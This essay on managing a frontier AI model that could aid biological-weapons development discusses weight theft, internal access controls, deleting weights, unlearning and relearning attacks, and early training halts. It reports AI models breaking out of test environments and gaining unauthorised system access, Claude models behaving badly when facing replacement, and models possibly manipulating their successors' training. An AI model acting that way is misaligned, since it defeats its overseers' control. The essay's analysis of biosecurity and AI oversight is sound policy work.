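RAND knows of one clear case, and possibly a second, in which a leading model leaked and could not be recovered. It cites news reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In 2023, a hacker also reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

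The closest known case to a break-in at a withheld model involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected cyber defenders. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published the story later that month.

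Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights. The group had used a model running on computers that Anthropic or a contractor controlled, so Anthropic could still cut off that access, which it could not have done if the group had taken a copy of the weights.

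David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach was bound to happen. About 40 companies had permission to use the model, and he thought thousands of their employees could probably reach it. That is a good argument for keeping the list of approved organisations short. Lindner also concluded that if an online chat group could get in, China already had. A breach that began with a contractor's access doesn't show that China got in, though it may well have the ability.

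None of these incidents was a confirmed case of a state stealing weights that a developer was withholding. States rarely announce such thefts and victims may not notice them, so these incidents are better evidence about careless handling of access than about how safe the weights are from spies.

### METR's argument about unreleased models

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that many AI companies' safety policies and outside evaluators, including METR itself, focused too much on testing models just before release. Such testing makes sense for cars and toys, where most of the danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm the public before release, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended.

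METR then compared how easily a developer can reverse the decisions to train a model, use it internally and sell it. Taking the model off sale ends the risk from customers, and stopping internal use ends the risk from staff. Training is the hardest to reverse because stopping it does not remove the risk of theft, which lasts as long as the weights exist without strong security.

METR concluded that developers should forecast what a model will be able to do, avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle, and secure the weights before training anything more powerful. Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens must already take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. On this reasoning, a developer that waits for a late trial result before improving its security does so after training the model, which is the least reversible step.

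METR's point about theft is hard to dispute because strong security takes a long time to build. It matters most for a model that could replace a leading weapons specialist, since a hostile state would need only one stolen copy to gain that expertise.

Some incidents in 2026 are relevant to METR's concern about models acting by themselves. In July, Matt O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI was investigating how its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had deliberately run the models without cybersecurity safeguards, and a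 misconfiguration in another organisation's testing environment had let them reach the internet.

These incidents involved hacking, not biology, but they show that a supposedly closed environment can fail because of a mistake. A developer that moved a dangerous model to an isolated network would need to test, and keep testing, that the network was isolated.

### Who can use the model inside the company

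Some employees can ask a model questions, and a smaller number can read or copy its weights. An employee who can only ask questions can't copy the model, but might get dangerous answers that the public version would block. A developer therefore has to restrict both kinds of access.

RAND's SL3 controls for model weights include software that lets staff run the model but makes the weights difficult to copy, and a requirement that more than one person approve sensitive actions. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's researchers thought better software could ease the conflict, since most people who work with a model don't need to read the weights themselves.

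Limits on what people can ask the model have to cover contractors as well as employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where the company collected human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted in the report that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers.

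How dangerous this was depends on who applied for the work. At the earlier illustrative rate of one would-be attacker in ten million people, a random group of 50,000 would almost certainly contain none. But contractors are not a random group, because someone looking for an unfiltered model would have had a reason to apply. The episode also shows that a developer can filter its public product strictly while giving a large group of outsiders unfiltered access for almost a year.

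A company can limit access to the less restricted version to staff on a particular project. It can also log every request and answer, and require a second person to approve work on sensitive subjects. Approval can stop misuse before it happens, but it slows everyone down. Logging interferes less, but the employee already has the answer by the time someone reviews the log.

Tighter security and limits on internal use are worth little if senior people can ignore them. Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends an internal usage policy that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers cannot bypass. It also recommends accounting for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product, and for staff who might modify a model without permission. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

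Anthropic wrote these recommendations for models that can automate AI research, not specifically for models that help with weapons. A developer could follow the policy exactly and still keep a model that crossed a biological halt threshold without applying the strictest internal controls. Governments may also impose limits. In June 2026, a US government directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using two models.

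The public might never hear about such a model. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model it uses only internally if the model brings significantly greater risks from automated research or from AI systems pursuing their own goals. Help with biological weapons counts towards this requirement only for models that Anthropic releases. The company can still choose to report more than the policy requires.

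### Using the model to build its successor

A developer may keep a model inside the company for a long time. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it. A developer can learn from such a model, or have it do research, without selling access to it.

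Using the old model for internal research can pass a dangerous ability on to the next model, and how much passes on depends on the kind of use. A successor trained from the old weights is likely to keep most of the old model's abilities. A developer that instead trains the successor on the old model's answers can leave out those about biology and pass on less. If engineers use the old model only to write code and run experiments, little of its knowledge of biology would pass on directly, but the successor would be ready sooner and could acquire the same ability from its own training.

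Whoever writes the restrictions has to decide which of these uses to prohibit. A ban on reusing the weights is the easiest to define and disrupts the developer's work the least. A ban on all help with AI research would go furthest, but developers would resist it most, because research is one of the main reasons to keep an unreleased model running. Anthropic also cautions that models used widely inside AI companies might have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and tested.

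### Why researchers and defenders still need access

Strict limits on a withheld model also keep it from people who could use it to reduce danger. Mozilla said in April 2026 that it had used a preview of Claude Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If Anthropic had put the model on an isolated network open to only a few of its staff, the companies that maintain such software would have had to wait to use it.

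This reply is more convincing for hacking than for biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send the correction to its users within days, but a vaccine or treatment for a dangerous pathogen design takes far longer to develop, test and manufacture. Biologists may still need a capable model for that work, but they could often use one with filters on the most dangerous subjects.

METR recommends that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before using it widely inside the company, monitor what staff and models do, and tell the public how they make their decisions, but it does not ask them to stop all internal use. It accepts that openness can conflict with security and that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection.

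Researchers studying the model's danger also need access. Participants in the Active Site trial used models with the filters switched off, and a second trial to check a bad result would have to do something similar. Dozens of people with no laboratory experience would need to use the withheld model for weeks in a building with a biology laboratory. The developer would have to connect that laboratory to the isolated network or install a copy of the model there, and either would give an attacker another place to attack.

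## Delete the weights

Every other way of handling a dangerous model has to keep working for as long as the weights exist. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of taking a well-guarded model. The chance of at least one theft over ten years is then about 40%. If the developer deletes every copy before anyone steals one, the chance of theft drops to zero, and employees can't misuse the model either.

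Deletion also protects against a later change of policy, such as Anthropic's softening of its security plans between 2025 and July 2026. A company can also change owners, go bankrupt or receive a government demand for access. If the weights still exist, its future managers could release a model that their predecessors had withheld.

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, considers a very similar situation in *On model weight preservation*. In his example, a Claude model that has been on sale for some time turns out to be extremely good at making biological weapons. He argues that the developer must be able to shut the model down quickly, and that keeping the weights afterwards could be unacceptably reckless because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out.

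Deleting the weights removes the risk of theft only if every copy is deleted. A forgotten backup can still be stolen, and nobody is likely to be guarding it.

### Finding every copy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current guidance on erasing data, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), in September 2025. It is for organisations of all kinds and does not deal with AI models specifically. In the public draft from that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is. They warn that an organisation without that knowledge will probably lose control of some of the devices that hold the information.

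For a model that has been on sale for months, making the list could be most of the work.

| What to find | Where it may be | Why the developer might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights and checkpoints | The developer's main storage | A long training run can leave many checkpoints |
| Fine-tuned versions | Research teams' storage, customer services | They have different names and may look like separate models |
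| Distilled models | Product teams' storage | They are smaller models with weights of their own |
| Serving copies | Drives and chip memory in each data centre | Machines may keep a local copy after the service ends |
| Backups | Other sites, offline drives | Backup systems make copies automatically |
| Partners' copies | Cloud companies, outside testers, government agencies | The developer does not control the storage |

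A fine-tuned version is one that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Some are only a small file of changes, which is useless without the original weights. Others are complete models with most of the original's abilities, so the developer has to delete them too.

Distilled models are harder to classify. A small model trained on the large one's answers may have learned little biology, and the developer could test it before deciding whether to delete it. Whoever writes the deletion rule has to specify whether it covers such models.

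### Destroying the copies

The draft guidance describes three methods, in increasing order of protection. The first is to "clear" a device, which means overwriting all the storage a user can normally reach. This stops simple attempts to recover the data, but the solid-state drives common in data centres have spare storage that ordinary commands can't address, and old data may remain there.

To "purge" a device, the organisation uses stronger techniques, such as the drive's own erase commands, so that even a state-of-the-art laboratory could not recover the data. The drive may still be usable afterwards. To "destroy" it, the organisation makes both the data and the device unusable, for example by melting or burning it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much data in a small area that fragments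 may be readable. Data may also be readable on a drive that has had a hole shot through it.

Cryptographic erasure is a quicker way to purge data. If a drive holds only encrypted data, destroying the key makes the data unreadable, typically in a fraction of a second. This suits a model with terabytes of weights in several data centres. It may be the only practical method for cloud storage, because the customer has no access to the physical drives.

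Destroying the encryption key erases the weights only if the developer encrypted them before storing them, since encrypting a drive later can leave older, unencrypted data behind. The developer must also destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups and those that another organisation holds for safekeeping. NIST said when announcing the final version of its guidance that it now clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

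A running model's weights are also in the chips' working memory, often unencrypted. That memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the developer has to shut down the machines as well as destroy the keys.

Staff should then check that each erasure worked and record it. The draft includes a sample certificate for this. Certificates can show that the developer erased the drives on its list, but not that the list was complete. That gap is a bigger problem when one state has to convince another that it has deleted the weights.

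### How long it would take to rebuild the model

Deleting the weights leaves intact the training data, the code, the records of which settings worked, and what the staff remember. A developer with all of these could train a similar model in weeks or months, without repeating the failed experiments that preceded the first one.

RAND put the cost of Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that computing needs halve every eight months. If that rate continues and the price of computing power stays the same, the cost after *t* months is roughly $200 million × 2^(−*t*/8).

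| Time since the original training | Cost of matching the model |
|---|---|
| At once | $200 million |
| 8 months | $100 million |
| 2 years | $25 million |
| 3 years | $9 million |
| 4 years | $3 million |
| 5 years | $1 million |

The delay from deletion therefore depends on who wants the model. A large AI company or a rich state could pay $200 million immediately, so deletion would delay it only by the length of a training run, provided it had the chips and the expertise. A group with $10 million would have to wait almost three years, and one with $1 million about five. Each doubling of the model's original cost would add eight months to these waits.

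These are loose estimates. The eight-month figure describes general performance from 2012 to 2023, so the compute needed for a given ability in biology may have fallen at a different rate. Falling chip prices would shorten the waits. Having to hire people who can train a large model would lengthen them, and a small group might never manage it.

Most attackers would not need to train anything if a comparable model became available to download. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that models with published weights are six to twelve months behind the leading private ones. If a trial result arrives eight months after a model's release, roughly as in the Active Site case, a comparable public model might already have been available for two months or might still be four months away. Deletion would then delay an attacker who can use a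 downloaded model by at most four months.

The wait could be longer if developers who publish weights leave hazardous biology data out of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples among specialised biology models. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. A general-purpose model trained with similar omissions could match the deleted model on most tasks and still be worse at this one.

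The ten-year risk of theft given at the start of this section therefore overstates what deletion prevents. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, stealing the old one adds almost no danger. Deletion helps most in the first months and when the model is far ahead of its rivals. It would also help more under a halt that stopped other developers from training a replacement.

### Removing the knowledge but keeping the model

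A developer who tries to remove only a model's dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning, still has to delete the original weights. Unlearning usually means training the finished model a little more so that it does badly on a chosen subject and as well as before on everything else. This produces an edited copy and leaves the original just as dangerous.

One of the two meanings of unlearning is producing the model that would have existed without certain training texts. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, produced exactly that model by returning to a checkpoint from before the model saw the texts and repeating the training without them. In one test that removed a random 5% of the examples, all 2.8 billion numbers matched those from a separate run of the same procedure.

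The method works only if the developer recorded the order of the data, the random numbers and other details during the original training. It also saves little work when the unwanted texts are scattered through the data, because the developer then has to repeat nearly the whole run. Biology is likely to be scattered this way in internet text.

The more common approach is to suppress the knowledge without changing the training history. The knowledge can remain in the weights even when suppression looks successful, so researchers train the edited model again to see how quickly the knowledge returns.

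Xiao and colleagues ran such a test on an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They suppressed the knowledge behind all the questions, retrained the model on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%, chosen to have little information in common with the rest. If the score on that 20% rose, the model must have kept much of the knowledge behind those questions, because the retraining had not supplied it.

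| Version of the model | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used method (RMU) | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Best new combination | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 64.0%, and guessing would give about 25%. Further training thus undid most of the widely used method's effect. That method also reduced the score on a test of general knowledge from 65.1% to 45.5%. The best new combination resisted further training much better and left the general knowledge score at 64.5%.

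Xiao and colleagues argue that attackers can easily reverse ordinary unlearning because it mainly changes a few dominant patterns of activity inside a model, which account for most of the variation between one text and another. They estimate that the share of a change an attacker reverses after *T* steps of training is about 1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*), where *σ*² measures how much activity varies along a pattern and *c* is a constant. When *σ*² is large, the share approaches 100% within a few steps. Their method therefore mainly changes minor patterns, which take far longer to restore.

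This is real progress, but it was shown on a model much smaller than the leading ones and against one kind of attack. The result also depended on the settings, and with a poor choice of how many dominant patterns to avoid, the score after further training was 36.7%. However well the developer had removed the subject, a determined attacker could teach it to the model again by training it on biology textbooks.

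Other researchers have found the same weakness in the older methods. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a test in which researchers tried to keep a model trained on Wikipedia from knowing biology. After they used RMU to make the model unlearn it, 50 steps of further training brought the knowledge back. When they instead left the biology articles out of the training data from the start, it took 350 steps. Each step used about 260,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text, so an attacker would need about 13 million tokens in the first case and 91 million in the second.

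Measures taken during the original training seem to last even longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts out of the training data and also trained the model to predict them poorly. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Such methods could make the next model safer, but a developer who gets the trial result after training can no longer use them on the finished model.

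Unlearning is more useful when the developer keeps control of the weights. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) found that further training weakened the effect of their method too, but that the developer could often restore it by applying the same edit again, with little computation. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could reapply the edit after each job, but someone who stole the weights would not.

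The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warned in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that someone might reverse unlearning with modest effort, and that models might also infer the missing knowledge from related facts. Unlearning is therefore a reasonable extra safeguard for a model that stays on a developer's own servers, but a poor substitute for deletion when the main worry is theft.

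### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have already made a company delete AI models, though for privacy reasons. The best-known early case is the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

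The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with app users' biometric information, which included their photos. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. He contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google and Facebook paid large fines but kept the algorithms they built with improperly obtained data.

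Everalbum had to show compliance mainly through written statements sworn under penalty of perjury. It had to confirm each deletion, report again after a year and keep relevant records. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC said it would make the one-year report public. The FTC could demand documents, interview staff and pose as a customer, but the order did not require an independent technician to search the company's storage.

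An executive's signed statement is a reasonable way to check that a company has deleted an old face recognition model it has little to gain from keeping, but it is weak protection for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that foreign intelligence agencies might want. The executive could sign in good faith without knowing about a researcher's copy.

The order's wording is more directly useful, because a deletion rule for dangerous AI models could also cover any model developed in whole or in part from the original. That would include fine-tuned versions and successors trained on the original's answers. Read literally, it might also include a successor whose engineers had used the original only to write code, so a regulator would have to decide what "in part" covers. A narrow definition could let the dangerous ability survive in the next model, while one that was too broad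 might require the developer to delete almost everything it had built since.

### Destroying the evidence

The Everalbum order let the company keep material that it needed for pending litigation or that another law required it to keep. The company had to state what it was keeping and why, then confirm the deletion within 30 days of the obligation ending. An order to delete a dangerous model would need a similar exception, because investigators might want the weights as evidence of whether the developer's own tests should have caught the danger, or whether a successor model had inherited it.

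Researchers would also need the weights to repeat the trial. Transcripts and laboratory records can show what the model told the participants, and they were useful in the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, but they cannot show how the model would answer new questions. Training a replacement would not solve this because, as Abdullah X explains, the exact result of training depends on details such as the order of the data and how the hardware rounds numbers. The new model would be similar, but a second trial would not test the one that crossed the threshold.

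As a compromise, a reader who commented on Haggstrom's essay suggested moving the weights to a secure offline facility, letting safety researchers study them there, and setting a date for permanent deletion. The developer could encrypt the one remaining copy and destroy the key on that date. This would limit the exposure to perhaps a year or two while leaving time for a second trial. But whoever holds the key can postpone the date, and someone will usually want to run one more experiment. Giving an outside body control of the date would help.

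Deletion would also end the model's defensive uses. A developer can reduce this loss by letting vaccine researchers or security teams finish urgent work first, or by moving them to a safer model. The loss is largest when no other model can do the work, but that is also when deletion does the most to keep attackers from getting the model's abilities.

### If the trial was wrong

A trial can make a harmless model look dangerous by chance. Suppose a rule required deletion whenever people with the model did better than people without it, by the usual standard of statistical significance. If the model made no difference, about one trial in 40 would still trigger deletion. Requiring a second, independent trial to show the same result would reduce that to about one in 1,600. A second trial would not help if both had the same flaw, such as testing a task that has little to do with building a weapon.

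Deleting a model by mistake would be expensive, but the developer could recover from it. On the estimates above, a $200 million model would cost about $100 million to match after eight months, plus the sales lost in the meantime. A theft is harder to reverse, since nobody can make the thief give back every copy. The developer can avoid much of the cost of a mistake by taking the model offline at the first result and deleting it only if a second trial gives the same result. That seems better than immediate deletion unless the developer has reason to think even an offline copy is unsafe.

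### Promises to preserve old models

Some developers have their own reasons to keep weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This is hard to reconcile with its policy from earlier that year, in which it promised to delete a model it could not secure.

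Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving model weights. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and the company hoped that preservation would make retirement concern them less. Most speculatively, it thought that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

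Haggstrom accepts that these make a considerable case for preservation, and he takes the point about the models' welfare seriously. But he rejects the argument about bad behaviour. He argues that if people have to choose a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they should not have built and released it. Using the example of a model that turns out to be good at building weapons, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the commitment.

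In its constitution for Claude (a document that sets out the character and values it wants the model to have), Anthropic has since said it will preserve the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete them. The company could therefore delete them on the order of a court or regulator without breaking its word. It is less clear whether a bad trial result alone would count as an extreme case.

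In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model retired under the commitment. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to it, though an encrypted copy on an offline drive would be enough to satisfy the commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that a promise tied to the company's lifetime leaves the models at risk if the company fails, and suggests arranging for others to take them over. Anthropic now says it will try to find a way to preserve them even if it fails. If a model had crossed a halt threshold, transferring it would give a dangerous file to a new owner, whose security might be worse.

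## Halt training earlier, on weaker evidence

Any measure for dealing with a finished model can fail. People who favour an earlier halt therefore think it is a mistake to wait for a human trial and then have to rely on such measures. They would stop training when earlier warning signs appear, knowing that some will be wrong.

The best argument for halting earlier is that a mistaken halt is easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to continue. A developer that halts a training run unnecessarily loses time and money but can resume from the last checkpoint, while nobody can undo a theft of the model or an outbreak. Models also no longer score low on biology questions, so a developer that keeps training while it waits for a trial lacks that reassurance.

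### Why beginners may benefit last

The published laboratory trials recruited beginners, who have to work out what to ask, recognise bad advice and carry out every step. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step needs help only with that step. As models improve, they may therefore be able to get skilled people past an obstacle before they can guide a beginner through the whole job. If so, by the time results from a trial with beginners cross a halt threshold, earlier models may have been helping skilled users for a year or more.

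Some of the best-known biological attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Such research can have a legitimate purpose, but the cases show that trained people already use a chatbot for it.

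There is less evidence that skilled users gain more. In a GPT-4 trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, the model raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and thought the model's cautious, high-level answers would probably do little for novices but might help experienced people find the obstacles in a project and use biological design software. The expert testers based this on their judgement and did not measure uplift.

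Zhang and colleagues found a large gain for beginners on computer-based tasks, which is a reason not to overstate the argument. But the argument is about who first becomes dangerous, and they may not be the people whose scores improve most.

Beginners also far outnumber experts. At the earlier illustrative rate of one would-be attacker per ten million people, a service with 300 million users has 30 would-be attackers. If 200,000 of those users have doctorates in biology, the expected number of attackers among them is 0.02. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner for the two groups to be equally dangerous. That is possible while beginners have almost no chance of success, but it becomes less plausible as models improve. However, experts may be more likely to try than this uniform rate implies.

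Trials with experts would give an earlier warning, but METR expects them to be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. For now, anyone who wants to stop training early will therefore have to rely on evidence other than expert trials.

### A safety buffer

A developer can allow for imperfect tests by halting training before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic (2023) planned to do this in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It designed its tests to be set off by abilities slightly weaker than the ones it feared. If a model set off a test before Anthropic had the security measures for the next level of danger, the company would pause training.

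Anthropic measured the distance in effective compute, which treats better methods as if they were extra computing power. If a new technique gives the same performance with half the computing power, a developer that adopts it and keeps using all its chips has doubled its effective compute. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase, even during a training run. It aimed for a sixfold margin between the point where a test would trigger and the point of real concern.

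The margin had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a test triggers at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. In the worst case, the developer tests at 99 units, sees no warning and does not test again until effective compute has quadrupled to 396. It can then grow by another half before the danger begins, which gives staff time to finish the evaluation. With a fourfold margin, the danger would begin at 400, and they would have almost no time.

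Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) roughly estimates that the effective compute of leading models grew 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about six months and a fourfold increase a little under five. In the worst case, the evaluators would have about six weeks.

Six weeks is long enough to run a set of exam questions but not a laboratory trial. The Active Site trial took nearly eight months to report, and effective compute would grow about 11-fold in that time. If tests were also spaced a fourfold increase in effective compute apart, the margin would have to be more than 40-fold. A developer would then stop training about a year before its models became dangerous.

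Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the margin would fail. If a model had already passed the danger point during training, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. If it found that it had underestimated the capabilities of a model already on sale, it would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the margin to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

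Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right size confidently. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. It had relied instead on observations and rough predictions, which it thought posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It also lengthened the maximum interval between thorough assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing.

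Some of the original plan survived. A fourfold increase still required thorough tests, and if a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could set a stricter limit on further training. Anthropic also kept its commitment to pause in some circumstances, but dropped it in 2026, largely because of competition.

There was good reason to drop the margin, because to set one a developer has to know how much ability the next increase in compute will add, and one large laboratory trial cannot show a trend. A regulator could still choose a wide margin by judgement, but that would halt some models that were nowhere near dangerous.

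### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to show that each model was far enough below the danger thresholds. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed one. Uncertainty was enough to require action, so Anthropic did not have to say exactly where the danger began.

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At launch, the company said it had not determined whether the model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards but would apply them anyway. It had begun preparing them after deciding that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them but a later one might.

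The evidence was mixed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors in their plans than those with only the internet. Claude models had also gone from below expert level to comfortably above it on a virology test within a year. But an eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 had found no sign of uplift, and the company accepted that writing a plan was an imperfect substitute for actually acquiring a weapon.

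In a report for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' tests. One of Anthropic's danger thresholds puzzled them. It was a fivefold uplift over an internet-only score of 25%, which seemed to require a score of 125%. They still considered the precaution largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

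The precaution did not stop training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave its systems, and with classifiers to block help with weapons. Under its 2024 rules, Anthropic could keep training more capable models once the stricter security was in place. It also kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It released Claude Opus 4.1 in August.

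If the same uncertainty had triggered a halt, the consequences would have been far greater. In mid-2025 Ho and Berg found no published information about biological risk tests from four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). A company that has not tested a model cannot rule out that it is dangerous, so those four would have had to stop too. That might encourage companies to test. But the halt would also be hard to lift, because showing that a model gives no meaningful help takes a very large trial. Even the Active Site trial was too small, so a cautious regulator could have kept the halt in place after seeing its result.

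### Stopping on a quick test

A proxy evaluation produces results in days. SecureBio had access to two unreleased checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. In that week it ran four sets of exam questions and two sets of longer computer tasks, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the model.

The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on one exam of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists with internet access had averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The checkpoint outscored every human expert on all four exams, except one person who had answered only two questions on one of them.

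Results were less clear on the longer tasks, which required the model to use software. The checkpoint beat the median expert at tasks such as designing DNA fragments, but did not beat the best existing models. It refused so many of the protein design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. A halt rule based on these tasks would need to test a version of the model that does not refuse.

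A regulator could require a developer to test checkpoints during a training run and to stop the run if one outscored, say, 90% of experts. An unfinished model may do worse than its knowledge allows, so in 2023 Anthropic planned to give each checkpoint some of the final training before testing it. It also considered running a simple multiple-choice test first and a more thorough one only if the model did well, which would make frequent testing less expensive.

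The main difficulty is choosing which score should halt training. Earlier OpenAI models had already outscored all the experts on three of SecureBio's four exams, so a rule to halt training at that level would have stopped the company before it trained GPT-5.5. Ho and Berg also consider high scores to be highly ambiguous evidence of danger.

### Would it have been a false alarm?

A trigger based on exam scores could go wrong. OpenAI's o3 had already scored high enough to set off a 90% rule by summer 2025, when Hong and colleagues gave it and other leading models to beginners and found no significant benefit.

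The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 experienced forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' median was 40%. A committee of experts deciding whether to halt training in mid-2025 could easily have overestimated the result in the same way.

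Supporters of early action can reply that the trial did not show the models to be harmless. It was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that a lack of laboratory experience should not provide much comfort, because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. On this view, a halt in 2025 would have been early, as a safety buffer is meant to ensure.

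How early to halt training depends on what a new trial would find. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, a halt begun in 2025 would have lasted at least five years without the danger becoming large. But they made those predictions before the reanalysis showed how much the advice had improved, and they had been wrong about the first trial. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would do more than any further argument to settle whether the exam scores were a false alarm or a timely warning.

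### What each mistake costs

A false alarm delays useful products, leaves expensive chips idle and lets rivals catch up if they keep training. A government might also hesitate to order a third halt after two that turned out to be unnecessary.

The forecasters' answers give a rough idea of the cost of missing a real danger. They estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Their estimate rose to 0.7% when they assumed that a repeat trial had found 25% success with models and 5% without. An increase of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected loss of $4 billion for each year the danger continues.

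Suppose an early halt comes a year before a trial would have required one. If the model is dangerous, halting early avoids that year's expected loss, *M*. If it is harmless, halting early causes a loss of *F*. If the model has probability *p* of being dangerous, halting early is better on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

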